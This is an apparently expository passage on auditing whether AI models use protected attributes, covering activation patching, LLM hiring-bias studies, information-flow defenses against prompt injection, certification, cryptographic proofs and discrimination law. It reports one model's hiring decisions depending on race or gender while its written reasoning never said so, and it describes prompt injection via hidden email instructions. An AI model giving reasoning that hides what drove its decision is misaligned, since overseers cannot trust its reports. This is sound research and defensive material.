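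The guarantee also does not cover a neural network's later layers, which are not linear. Belrose and colleagues suspect that erasing information so that no method can recover it, without destroying much else, is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

Instead of deleting information, an auditor can replace it with the corresponding information from another input. This is called activation patching, or an interchange intervention. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with an example:

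1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the stored ones.
3. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

One can also swap only the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction v, a vector of length 1. If a₁ and a₂ are the activations for the first and second inputs, the patched activations are

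a₂ + (v·a₁ − v·a₂)v

Causal abstraction tests an explanation of a whole decision by swapping activations between pairs of inputs. The auditor writes the explanation as a small causal model, for instance "approve if income is high and group is 0". For each pair, the auditor runs the causal model on the first input but with the group from the second, which gives a predicted decision. The auditor then runs the network on the first input, replaces the activations that supposedly hold the group with those from the second, and checks whether the network makes the predicted decision. The share of pairs for which it does is the interchange intervention accuracy.

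### Neutralising race and gender in hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited activations to stop language models from favouring job candidates by race or gender. They added names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman to 111 real CVs of IT workers, then asked each model whether to interview the candidate. They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four with published weights. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness.

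The models showed almost no bias when given a simple prompt. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, including the company's name and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. With these details, the commercial models selected Black candidates for interviews more often than White candidates, by 7 to 9 percentage points on average.

The instructions failed unpredictably. Mistral Small's racial gap was 4.1 points under one instruction and 14.9 under another. Asking commercial models to reason before answering reduced their average gaps to under 4 points, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates raised the gaps again to between 5 and 8. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this comparison.) Passages about diversity in Meta's text might have explained the direction of the bias, but deleting them left gaps of similar size. In one test, Claude 4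 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either as a factor.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the four models whose weights were available:

1. They ran each model on a separate set of synthetic decision scenarios and averaged its activations for each group at each layer.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, scaled the result by how much each activation normally varies, and set its length to 1. This gave a direction u for race and another for gender.
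3. They found b, the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u.
4. While the model assessed CVs, they moved its activations v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u. They did this for both directions, at every layer and every word.

Setting the component along u to zero severely impaired the Gemma-3 models. The next table shows each model's interview rate for Black candidates minus its rate for White candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means the model favoured White candidates. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

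| Model | Simple prompt | Realistic prompt | Realistic prompt, edited model | MMLU before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 79.9%, 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 75.7%, 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 77.3%, 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 73.2%, 69.5% |

The edit also worked when the only sign of race was an alumni network at a historically Black college or a predominantly White one. Before the edit, Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B each favoured the Black colleges by 7.6 points. Afterwards, they favoured the White ones by 1.0 and 2.1 points. The edit seems to have affected information about race that the models inferred from a proxy, though Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and region.

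The edits did well at reducing average gaps, but a small average gap does not prove that the edited models ignored race and gender. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. Its largest gender gap before the edit was 3.6 points.

The edit closed the gap but also raised both interview rates. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B selected 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates for interview before the edit, and 67% of both afterwards. Karvonen and Marks say that such shifts mainly reflect the correction of bias, but correcting bias should produce a rate between 48% and 59%. Running the unedited model on CVs without names or pronouns would show whether the blinded rate is closer to the original rates or to 67%.

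### An edit that did not transfer

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with two small models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct. They invented university and job applicants whose names suggested their race. Gemma admitted 62% of White applicants to university and 50% of Black applicants. Prompts against discrimination either increased its bias or made it reject nearly everyone.

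Nguyen and Tan used interchange interventions to search for a "race subspace", a set of directions along which swapping activations had the same effect as swapping names. At the best layer, the swap gave the predicted admissions decision 85% of the time. They then replaced each applicant's activations in this subspace with the average across races, and their bias score fell from 13.5 to 5.8. The score runs from 0 to 50 and measures how much decisions vary with race when qualifications are identical.

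They then tried the admissions subspace in three new settings:

- In hiring, the bias score fell from 7.3 to 2.7. But removing a random subspace of the same size reduced it to 4.0, so much of the improvement may have had nothing to do with race.
- When the admissions prompt listed qualifications as bullet points instead of prose, the score fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but only because Gemma's admission rate fell from 41% to 4%. A model that rejects everyone has a bias score of zero.
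- When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, the score fell from 22.3 to 4.8. Averaging the whole layer across applicants did almost as well, at 5.1.

Nguyen and Tan's results may differ from Karvonen and Marks's because Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last word of the prompt, while Karvonen and Marks edited every layer at every word, in much larger models. Even so, a lender that relies on an edit should retest it whenever its prompt format changes.

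### How these tests can mislead

Removing a component that a model uses may have no effect, because another component can take over. McGrath and others, as described by Makelov and colleagues, found that normally inactive components in large language models can become active when an earlier one is disabled. Suppose one component of a lender's model refuses everyone in group 1, and a backup does the same whenever the first gives no signal. Deleting either one alone changes no decisions, even though the decisions depend on group. As with other redundant causes, the auditor would have to remove both together to detect this.

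Erasure can also make a model appear to use information that it doesn't use. Suppose high incomes are more common in group 0, and model A stores income in a single activation. That activation predicts group, so LEACE erases it completely. Model A then makes the same decision about everyone. An auditor might conclude that model A had used group, when it had used only income.

The amount of this damage depends on the erasure method. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from every layer of several language models, recalculating the erasure at each layer from the first onward. For LLaMA 7B, the average error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older method that also blocks linear predictors raised it to 3.24. The researchers attribute the larger increase to damage to other useful information, and note that using the older method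 alone would have exaggerated the model's reliance on part of speech.

Patching part of the activations has a different problem, which Makelov and colleagues call an interpretability illusion. Suppose a model has two activations. The first is 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 0, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The second is 0 for everyone, and the model would refuse anyone for whom it exceeded 0.4. Group has no effect on this model's decisions.

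Patching from an applicant in group 1, with activations (1, 0), into one in group 0, with activations (0, 0), along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 gives (0.5, 0.5). The second activation now exceeds 0.4, so the model refuses. The patch caused this refusal by activating a path that is inactive for both real applicants, even though the result makes it look as if v carries the group information the model uses.

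Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real language models, including on a task where the model completes a sentence with one of two names. According to their figures, quoted in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When patching a direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, that is a warning sign of an illusion but not proof, since a direction that Makelov and colleagues validated as genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at its location.

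Nguyen and Tan searched for the direction with the desired effect on the output, and such searches are especially prone to this illusion. But they searched in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model adds to, where Makelov and colleagues think the illusion is less likely. Matched pairs are the simplest check on whether the path matters for real applicants.

### Matching the claim to the test

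Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort evidence about a model's internals into three levels, and argue that evidence at one level does not justify claims at a higher one. Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. For a lender's model, the levels would be:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
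|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict group | Group is decodable at that layer | The model's decisions depend on group |
| Editing that layer changes approval rates | This edit affects decisions on applications like those tested | The layer is the only route by which group matters, or a necessary one |
| For one refused applicant, a particular edit would have led to approval | The edit would have changed this decision | The same edit would work for other applicants |

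Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers about the insides of models, and found that about half could be read as going beyond what their methods supported. Researchers often patch a component, see the output change, and call it "the" mechanism. The experiment shows that changing the component is enough to change the output, but other components might do the same job.

They consider claims at the third level largely unverifiable. This seems too pessimistic for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, since an auditor can run the same application with and without the edit. It is much harder to show that the edit changed only the applicant's group.

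If erasing group at one layer changes no decisions in a large sample, the auditor can conclude only that this erasure rarely changes decisions on similar applications. To conclude that the model does not use group, the auditor must also show that the erasure removed group in every form that later layers could use, that group did not reach the output by another route, and that earlier layers had not already used it.

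## Withheld inputs, program analysis and cryptographic proof

If a model never receives the field that records an applicant's group, changing that field cannot change the decision. An auditor can therefore rule out direct use of the field without testing the model or tracing the group through its activations. The auditor still has to check the software that prepares the input, because a name, a photograph or a covering letter can also reveal the group.

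### Leaving the field out

Withholding a field from a model leaves in place other inputs that correlate with it. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) describes a recruiting model that favoured men because its training data came mostly from men. Removing explicit gender markers did not solve the problem, because correlated features such as attendance at an all-women college remained. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) identifies two more problems with withholding inputs. A model may be less accurate for a group with few training examples, whether or not group membership is an input. Some policies also require the withheld information. A lender that may treat age as relevant only above a certain threshold cannot apply that rule without knowing applicants' ages.

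A published audit illustrates how little a claim of withholding implies about outcomes. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated tools that substantially assist hiring decisions. HackerRank, a company that runs coding tests for employers, has a system that flags candidates who seem to have had outside help. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024) quotes HackerRank's statement that the system uses no race, gender or personally identifying information, either in training or when it assesses candidates. The summary also gives the share of each group that the system did not flag, from which the last column follows:

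| Group | Candidates | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 1,127 | 86.0% | 14.0% |
| Asian | 1,184 | 83.5% | 16.5% |
| White | 1,797 | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Black or African American | 1,070 | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| Men | 3,732 | 79.8% | 20.2% |
| Women | 2,112 | 78.4% | 21.6% |

The audit compares how often candidates in each group were not flagged. The rate for Black candidates is 0.89 times the rate for Hispanic candidates, and the audit's criteria require a justification only when this ratio is below 0.8. (The summary gives this ratio as 0.866, which does not match its own rates.) But the system flagged Black candidates 1.7 times as often as Hispanic candidates, and chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large in samples of this size.

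HackerRank's statement and these rates could both be correct. The system might respond to coding habits that differ between groups, or the groups might differ in how often they get help. None of the audit's listed criteria requires evidence that the system receives no race or gender data. An auditor would have to inspect the program and its inputs to check that.

Withholding also made the outcomes harder to measure. HackerRank had no self-declared race or sex for these candidates, so it estimated both from their names and could not assign a race to 1,053 people. Wrong guesses could hide or distort a real difference between groups.

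### Labels that follow information through an agent

An AI agent collects information as it works, by searching a mailbox or opening files, so nobody can list its inputs in advance and remove one, the way a lender can delete a column from a form. Information-flow control handles this by labeling each piece of data and updating the labels whenever the system combines data.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that uses two kinds of label. The first lists who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read anything derived from both. The second records whether the data came from a trusted source, and anything derived even partly from an untrusted source counts as untrusted.

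FIDES gives a language model's output the combined labels of everything the model has read, because it is hard to know which parts of its input the model drew on. Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the labels against a policy and blocks calls that break it. This is meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every such attack in a standard set of tests. A lender could adapt the method by labelling each applicant's group "not for credit decisions" and having the decision tool reject any request that carries this label.

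Under this rule, one labelled email restricts everything the agent does afterwards. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the email to another tool without reading it. If the task depends on the email's contents, the model can query a second model, which has no tools and must respond in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy may let a yes-or-no answer through because one bit is too little to carry an attacker's instructions. But one bit can reveal whether an applicant belongs to group 0 or group 1, so the lender would have to disable this exception.

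CaMeL, another system from 2025, also separates planning from reading. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model, again without tools, extracts information from documents. The program that runs the plan tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy allows or denies each tool call.

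FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of labelled data to forbidden places. Explicit secrecy does not cover information that the agent reveals through its choice of actions. Suppose a lender has one tool for approvals and another for refusals, and each takes only an application number. An agent that has read the applicant's group could choose between the tools based on that group. If the number carries no label, a policy that checks only the labels on the data the agent sends would allow either call.

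Non-interference would close this gap, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially ban any tool with public effects once the agent might have read something secret. That would severely limit an office assistant, but a lender might accept it, since it would only stop an agent that had read an applicant's group from deciding that applicant's case.

These systems also assume that the operator is trustworthy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that earlier such systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, treat the user, the planning model and the tools as trusted. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a policy that allows confidential data to go to unauthorised readers as long as no untrusted source influenced the action. These assumptions make sense against outside attackers, but a ban on using information applies to the operator, whose instructions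 count as trusted. Labelling the group also doesn't prevent the use of postcode as a proxy for it, unless someone labels postcode too.

### Proving that a program ignores an input

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it, so its conclusions can cover every possible input. A simple version keeps a list, for each variable, of the inputs that the variable might depend on. This is the result for Cousot's program, which copies x into y and then subtracts x:

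| Step | Value of y | Inputs listed for y |
|---|---|---|
| y = x | x | x |
| y = y − x | 0 | x |

The analysis wrongly reports that y depends on x because it follows variable names and does no algebra.

The list also has to account for branches. In the rule "if group is 1, refuse", nothing copies the group into the decision, but the group determines whether the refusal happens, a kind of flow that explicit secrecy leaves out. The analysis therefore adds group to the list for everything the branch can change.

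Such a list over-approximates dependence, meaning that it includes every input that matters but may also include some that don't. Urban and Müller design their analyses this way, so an input reported as unused is proven to be unused, but one reported as used may only be an input whose use the analysis could not rule out.

Over-approximating a program's behaviour too coarsely can break this guarantee. Model B uses group, but if an analysis assumed that either group might get either decision, every outcome would seem reachable from both groups, and group would wrongly count as unused under Urban and Müller's definition. They avoid this by sorting a program's runs by outcome before approximating them.

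Mazzucato, Campion and Urban, in *Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis*, extend the approach from whether an input matters to how much it matters. Their example is an aircraft alarm that rates the risk of a landing from 0 to 3, based on the plane's angle and speed. Which input matters more depends on the measure. Changing only the angle can move the rating by up to 3 levels, compared with 2 for speed, but changing only the speed can produce up to three different ratings, compared with two for the angle. For either measure, the analysis gives an upper bound on the input's impact, though the true impact may be lower.

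An upper bound could be useful to a lender whose model approves everyone with a score of at least 60. If the analysis proves that group can change a score by at most 2 points, then group cannot have decided the outcome for anyone who scored below 58 or at least 62. The auditor could concentrate on the applicants in between.

### Certifying neural networks

Neural networks are much harder to analyse exactly. Many use nodes that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. For any given pattern of nodes that are on and off, the network's scores follow a simple linear formula. But n nodes have 2ⁿ possible patterns, which is over a million for twenty nodes and a 386-digit number for 1,280.

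Urban and colleagues reduce the work by ignoring patterns that no input produces. Their tool, Libra, works roughly like this:

1. Divide the possible inputs into regions, without splitting along the sensitive input.
2. Run a quick approximate analysis of each region. If it shows that only one decision is possible there, the sensitive input makes no difference in that region.
3. If the quick analysis leaves only a few nodes that could be on or off, work backwards exactly from each decision to the inputs that produce it. Then ignore the sensitive input and look for overlaps. An overlap means that two people who differ only in the sensitive input get different decisions.
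4. Otherwise, divide the region further. Set it aside if it is already at the minimum size.

The tests used networks that predict income from census data. The table shows the best coverage among three versions of the quick analysis. The last column is limited to inputs describing white, single, privately employed blue-collar workers up to a certain age, which make up 0.009% of possible inputs.

| Hidden nodes | Share of all inputs analysed | Share of the narrow slice analysed |
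|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 80 | 61.4% | 99.96% |
| 320 | 24.3% | 99.94% |
| 1,280 | no result within 13 hours | 99.95% |

These percentages count every region that Libra finished analysing, including those where it found bias. For the three larger networks, Libra proved that the sensitive input made no difference anywhere in the part of the slice it covered. A certificate for such a slice can be valid and still apply to very few applicants.

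The figures date from 2019, so they do not show the limit of what is possible today. But Huang and colleagues' 2025 tool also had trouble confirming non-use, even for small networks that they had deliberately prevented from using age.

Certification can also reveal unintended use. Urban and colleagues took German credit records, kept the largest group sharing one age value, and copied that group with each of the other age values, so that age made no difference in the data. They trained eight small networks on the result. For loans above €1,000, the median network still gave different decisions to people who differed only in age across 6.7% of all possible inputs. When they added age bias to the data, the figure rose to 23.4%. Training a model on data in which an attribute is irrelevant therefore does not guarantee that the model ignores it.

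Better software will not remove the difficulty entirely. Suppose a model with only yes-or-no inputs refuses an applicant exactly when the applicant belongs to group 1 and the other answers satisfy some logical formula. The model uses group if and only if at least one set of answers satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such a set exists is the satisfiability problem, and no known method solves it quickly for every formula. Neural networks can encode these formulas, so a method that quickly decided whether any given network uses group would also solve satisfiability quickly. This is a worst case, and many actual networks may be easier to check. A developer can make the proof trivial by building a model that has no input for group.

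### Tying the audited model to the deployed one

The lender can influence what an auditor sees. The evidence described so far concerns only the program the auditor examined, and the lender might run a different one. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that answers to an auditor's own queries can be definitively attributed to the AI system, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. But even queries test only the system that is answering at the time.

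A cryptographic commitment can bind the lender to one model. The lender publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights and a secret random number. The hash reveals practically nothing about the weights, but the lender cannot feasibly find different weights that produce the same hash. An auditor who has examined the weights can check that they match the hash.

The lender must then show that the committed model made each decision. A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be "the model behind this hash, given this form, outputs 'refuse'". An applicant could verify the proof without seeing the weights. If the form has no group field, the proof also shows that no such field entered the calculation. However, the lender could encode the group in a harmless-looking field, such as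 the last digit of the application number, so the applicant or auditor also has to check the form.

In principle, the lender could also prove for each decision that the committed model gives the same result when the applicant's group is changed. This would cover every actual applicant without requiring an analysis of all possible inputs. It would still establish only that the model did not use the group directly.

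*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists several systems for proving that a model was run correctly, including zkGPT, for language models, and zkCNN, which can prove an image network's accuracy as well as its predictions. An approval rate, like accuracy, is computed over a set of examples, so similar methods could presumably prove a model's approval rate for each group.

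Proof systems work most easily with whole numbers and simple arithmetic, so they often approximate the model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that such approximations reduced accuracy by 1% to 4% in one system. A lender using that system would have to make its decisions with the approximated model, because the proof would not apply to the original.

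The same framework describes proofs of training, which can show that a committed model came from particular data and a particular algorithm without revealing the data or the weights. They do reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. They also require a lot of computation. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) took just under a second to prove one training update for a network with 10 million weights. At one second each, proving 100,000 updates would take about 28 hours, and current language models have far more weights.

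### Showing that a record was not used in training

Sometimes the prohibited information is a training record, such as the answer key to a test or the data of someone who has withdrawn consent. Removing a record's influence from a trained model is called unlearning. Developers can do this exactly, by retraining without the record, or approximately, by adjusting the weights until they are close to what retraining would have produced.

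Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no one can tell from a model's final weights whether its developer used a record, because training on different records can produce the same weights. At each training step, the developer takes a batch of records, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Suppose a disputed record would raise a weight by 5 and another record would raise it by 1, so the average is 3. Two other records that would raise it by 4 and 2 also average 3, so a batch of those two would produce the same weight without the disputed record.

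A training log kept by the developer does not solve the problem, because the developer can falsify it. The log records the weights after each step and the batch that supposedly produced them. To hide the use of a record, the developer can look for a batch without that record that would have had almost the same effect, and log that batch instead. An auditor who repeats the step with the logged batch will get nearly the same weights, and has to accept small differences because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware.

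Large batches make forgery easier. If σ² is the total variance of the change from a single record, and b is the number of records in a batch, then

Pr[ batch average is at least ε from the overall average ] ≤ σ² / (bε²)

The larger the batch, the more its average resembles that of any other large batch from the same source.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They sampled training steps that had used a chosen record, drew random batches without that record, and kept the batch that best reproduced each step. With batches of 1,000, the forged step produced weights within about a millionth of the originals. The difference stayed within a ten-thousandth even when they drew batches from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data. They acknowledge that such forgeries might not pass every method of verification.

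A forged log also doesn't mean that the record had no effect, since the developer chose the substitute batch to imitate that effect. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim is that the developer followed a particular procedure, which an auditor must be able to verify. The auditor would need evidence of where the data came from as well as proof that each calculation was done correctly, because the developer could correctly carry out the step with the forged batch.

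One remedy is to restrict the developer's choices before training starts. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that developers commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. If the seed fixes the order of the data, the developer can't pick a convenient batch afterwards. The paper also uses the fact that models temporarily fit recent training data unusually well, which helps an auditor test whether a given record was included.

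*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that creates the evidence during training. For every update, the system records hashes of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after, in a signed chain that the developer can add to but not alter. It also repeats some randomly chosen updates to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change. Anyone can later use the resulting certificate to check whether the training data included a particular sample. Training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 19% longer with this system.

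Repeating 1% of updates was enough to detect, almost every time, undeclared data in the amounts needed to corrupt a model. But if repetition is the only way to catch a false entry, a single one has a 99% chance of going undetected. The chance that all go undetected is 37% for a hundred false entries and 5% for three hundred. To rule out a single use with confidence, the system would have to repeat nearly every update.

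The certificate also depends on assumptions. In the fast version, part of the system is a disguised program running on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy, imitate or modify it. The record starts from the initial weights, so if those came from an earlier model, it doesn't cover that model's training data. Hashes match only exact text, so they would miss a paraphrase of the answer key.

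Xu and Strohmer's criterion for unlearning limits how much the released model reveals about whether a record was in the training data. An auditor can check this using the model's outputs and the original dataset. The usual standard compares the model with one retrained without the record, but an auditor doesn't have that second model, and because training is partly random, there is no single right version of it. Meeting Xu and Strohmer's criterion may be enough to protect someone's privacy, but it would not show that a developer had obeyed a ban on training with the record, because a model can meet the criterion even after being trained on that record.

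## How courts decide whether a protected attribute was used

Most discrimination cases concern decisions by people, and nobody can rerun a person's decision with one fact changed. Courts therefore infer from incomplete evidence whether a protected attribute influenced the decision, and they have rules about which side loses when the evidence is unclear. The same rules apply when an employer or a lender uses software to decide.

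US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that falls more heavily on a protected group, without sufficient justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not require a high-school diploma, which disproportionately excluded Black applicants, unless business necessity justified the requirement. *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) lists the questions that courts now ask: whether the practice falls disproportionately on a protected group, whether it has a substantial, legitimate justification, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same thing.

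A court can answer all of these questions without finding out whether anyone used the attribute, so disparate impact is a separate ground for liability, not a weaker proof of use. If the lenders' models screened job applicants instead, using model B would be disparate treatment. Model C, which accepts 45% of one group and 5% of the other, would be an obvious candidate for a disparate impact claim.

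### Two rejections under three causal tests

Suppose an employer's program rejects anyone without experience and anyone from group 1. This is model B's rule with experience in place of income. The employer wrote the rule and knows what it does. The program rejects Ruth and Carl, who both belong to group 1. Ruth has experience, but Carl does not.

The first test comes from *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Ann Hopkins was a senior manager at an accounting firm that declined to make her a partner. Some partners objected to how she treated staff, but one advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. The Supreme Court held that once an employee proves that sex was a motivating factor, the employer can avoid liability only by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Ruth would win under this test, but Carl would lose because the employer could prove that its experience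 requirement excluded him.

Congress changed that result in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An applicant claiming employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin can now establish a violation by proving that the attribute was a motivating factor in the decision. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision without that factor, it has still broken the law, but the applicant's remedies are limited. Carl could get a declaration that the employer broke the law, an order against using the rule, and legal fees, but not the job or damages.

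Other claims require but-for cause, which means the applicant must prove that the decision would have been different without the protected attribute. The Supreme Court applied this test to age discrimination in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), to retaliation against employees who complain of discrimination in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), and to race discrimination in contracts in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020). Carl loses under this test, and the employer doesn't have to prove anything.

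| Test | Ruth (experienced) | Carl (inexperienced) |
|---|---|---|
| Price Waterhouse | wins | loses if the employer proves it would have rejected him anyway |
| Civil Rights Act of 1991 | wins | wins, but gets no job or damages |
| But-for cause | wins | loses |

An attribute can be one of several but-for causes of a decision. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court gave the example of a car crash that happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal. Each failure was a but-for cause of the crash. So the employer can't answer Ruth's claim just by pointing to another factor that contributed to her rejection.

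*Bostock* also means that an employer can't always avoid liability by not collecting information. The Court imagined an application form with a single box for anyone who is Black or Catholic. An employer that rejected everyone who ticked the box would be discriminating, even if it never learned any applicant's race or religion.

### Where the technical definitions stop matching

The but-for test closely resembles Darwiche and Hirth's definition of a biased decision, since both depend on whether changing only the protected attribute would have changed the outcome for this person. The motivating-factor test is closer to Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause, under which Carl's group is a cause of his rejection even though his inexperience was enough to reject him.

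The second similarity is less exact. Suppose a manager applied the same rule by hand, checked experience first, and rejected Carl's application without looking at his group. Carl's group would not have motivated that decision. A manager who read the whole form and applied the same rule would have reached the same result, and an analysis of the rule's inputs and outputs can't distinguish the two managers.

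A bigger difference is that disparate treatment requires intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), Massachusetts gave veterans preference for civil service jobs, and over 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Supreme Court upheld the preference because unconstitutional discrimination requires choosing a policy "because of" its adverse effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. An engineer would classify veteran status as a strong proxy for sex regardless of the legislature's intent.

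Discrimination can be intentional without being hostile. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more than men into its pension plan because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but the Supreme Court still held that the employer had discriminated against individual women. A lender whose model takes the applicant's sex as an input could not defend the model by showing that sex predicts repayment.

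The law on intent developed around people who knew what rule they were applying. An employer that learns its model uses group, and keeps using the model anyway, seems to be in much the same position as one with a written rule based on group. It is less clear what a court should do if training produced model B's rule and nobody noticed. The decisions would depend on group in every technical sense, but it would be hard to identify anyone who intended that.

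### Who has to prove it

Employers rarely admit to discrimination, so *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973) set out a way to prove it indirectly. Percy Green, a Black mechanic, had taken part in illegal protests against the aircraft company that had laid him off. When he applied for a new job there, the company rejected him and cited the protests. Under the Court's procedure:

1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a protected group, that he was qualified, that the employer rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications.
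2. The employer offers a legitimate reason. It has to produce some evidence for the reason but does not have to prove it.
3. The applicant tries to show that the reason is a pretext, a false explanation that covers for discrimination.

The Court thought it especially relevant whether the company had kept or rehired white workers who took part in comparable acts. This comparison is a matched pair, but a loose one because the workers are real people, and the employer can nearly always point to some other difference between them.

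In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a judge who disbelieves the employer's stated reason for rejecting an applicant may infer discrimination but does not have to, since the employer might be hiding something else. An employer can also win because the applicant's evidence was too weak, so a verdict for the employer is not a finding that it ignored the protected attribute.

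Courts use a similar procedure for jury selection. American trial lawyers can reject some potential jurors without giving a reason, but *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) forbids prosecutors to do this because of race. If the pattern of rejections looks suspicious, the prosecutor must give a race-neutral reason, and the judge then decides whether it is the real one. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had rejected one man for his long, unkempt hair and his beard, and the Supreme Court held that a reason need not be plausible at the stage when the prosecutor offers it.

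Almost everything then depends on how judges detect pretext. Two cases show the kinds of evidence that have worked:

- In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the defence had obtained the prosecutors' notes decades after the trial. They had highlighted the names of Black potential jurors in green and marked them with a "B". Several of the reasons they had given in court also applied to white people whom they accepted.
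- In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the state had tried the same man six times and rejected 41 of the 42 Black potential jurors it could have rejected. At the last trial, prosecutors asked five rejected Black candidates 145 questions in total, and the eleven white jurors who served only 12.

Prosecutors in both cases had given explanations that sounded acceptable, so the courts compared those explanations with what the prosecutors had done. The hint experiments on language models similarly compare a model's written reasoning with what the model did.

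European Union law puts more of the burden of proof on the decision-maker. Under its equality directives, a claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the respondent must then prove that there was none. The rule draws on a 1989 case about Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer that paid supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Its employees couldn't tell how the supplements were calculated. Among 157 workers, men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The European Court of Justice held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer has to prove that its practice is not discriminatory.

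The court adopted this rule because a woman who could see only the totals could never have shown which supplement caused the gap, while the employer could explain its own system. The same reasoning applies to a loan applicant when only the lender can inspect the model. Under this rule, a lender that cannot explain a gap may lose, whereas an American applicant who claims disparate treatment has to persuade the court that the lender discriminated.

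The EU rule does not give claimants access to the evidence, though. In *Meister* (2012), a company rejected a qualified applicant twice and would not tell her whom it had hired or why. The European Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information, but a court could consider the refusal when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

### Past decisions as evidence

A long record can show a pattern that no single decision reveals. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), 79.1% of a Texas county's residents were Mexican American. Over eleven years, officials had summoned 870 people for grand juries, of whom 339 were Mexican American. Random selection from the population would have produced about 688. The Supreme Court measured the difference in standard deviations, the typical size of a chance fluctuation:

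(688 − 339) / √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) = 349 / 12 ≈ 29

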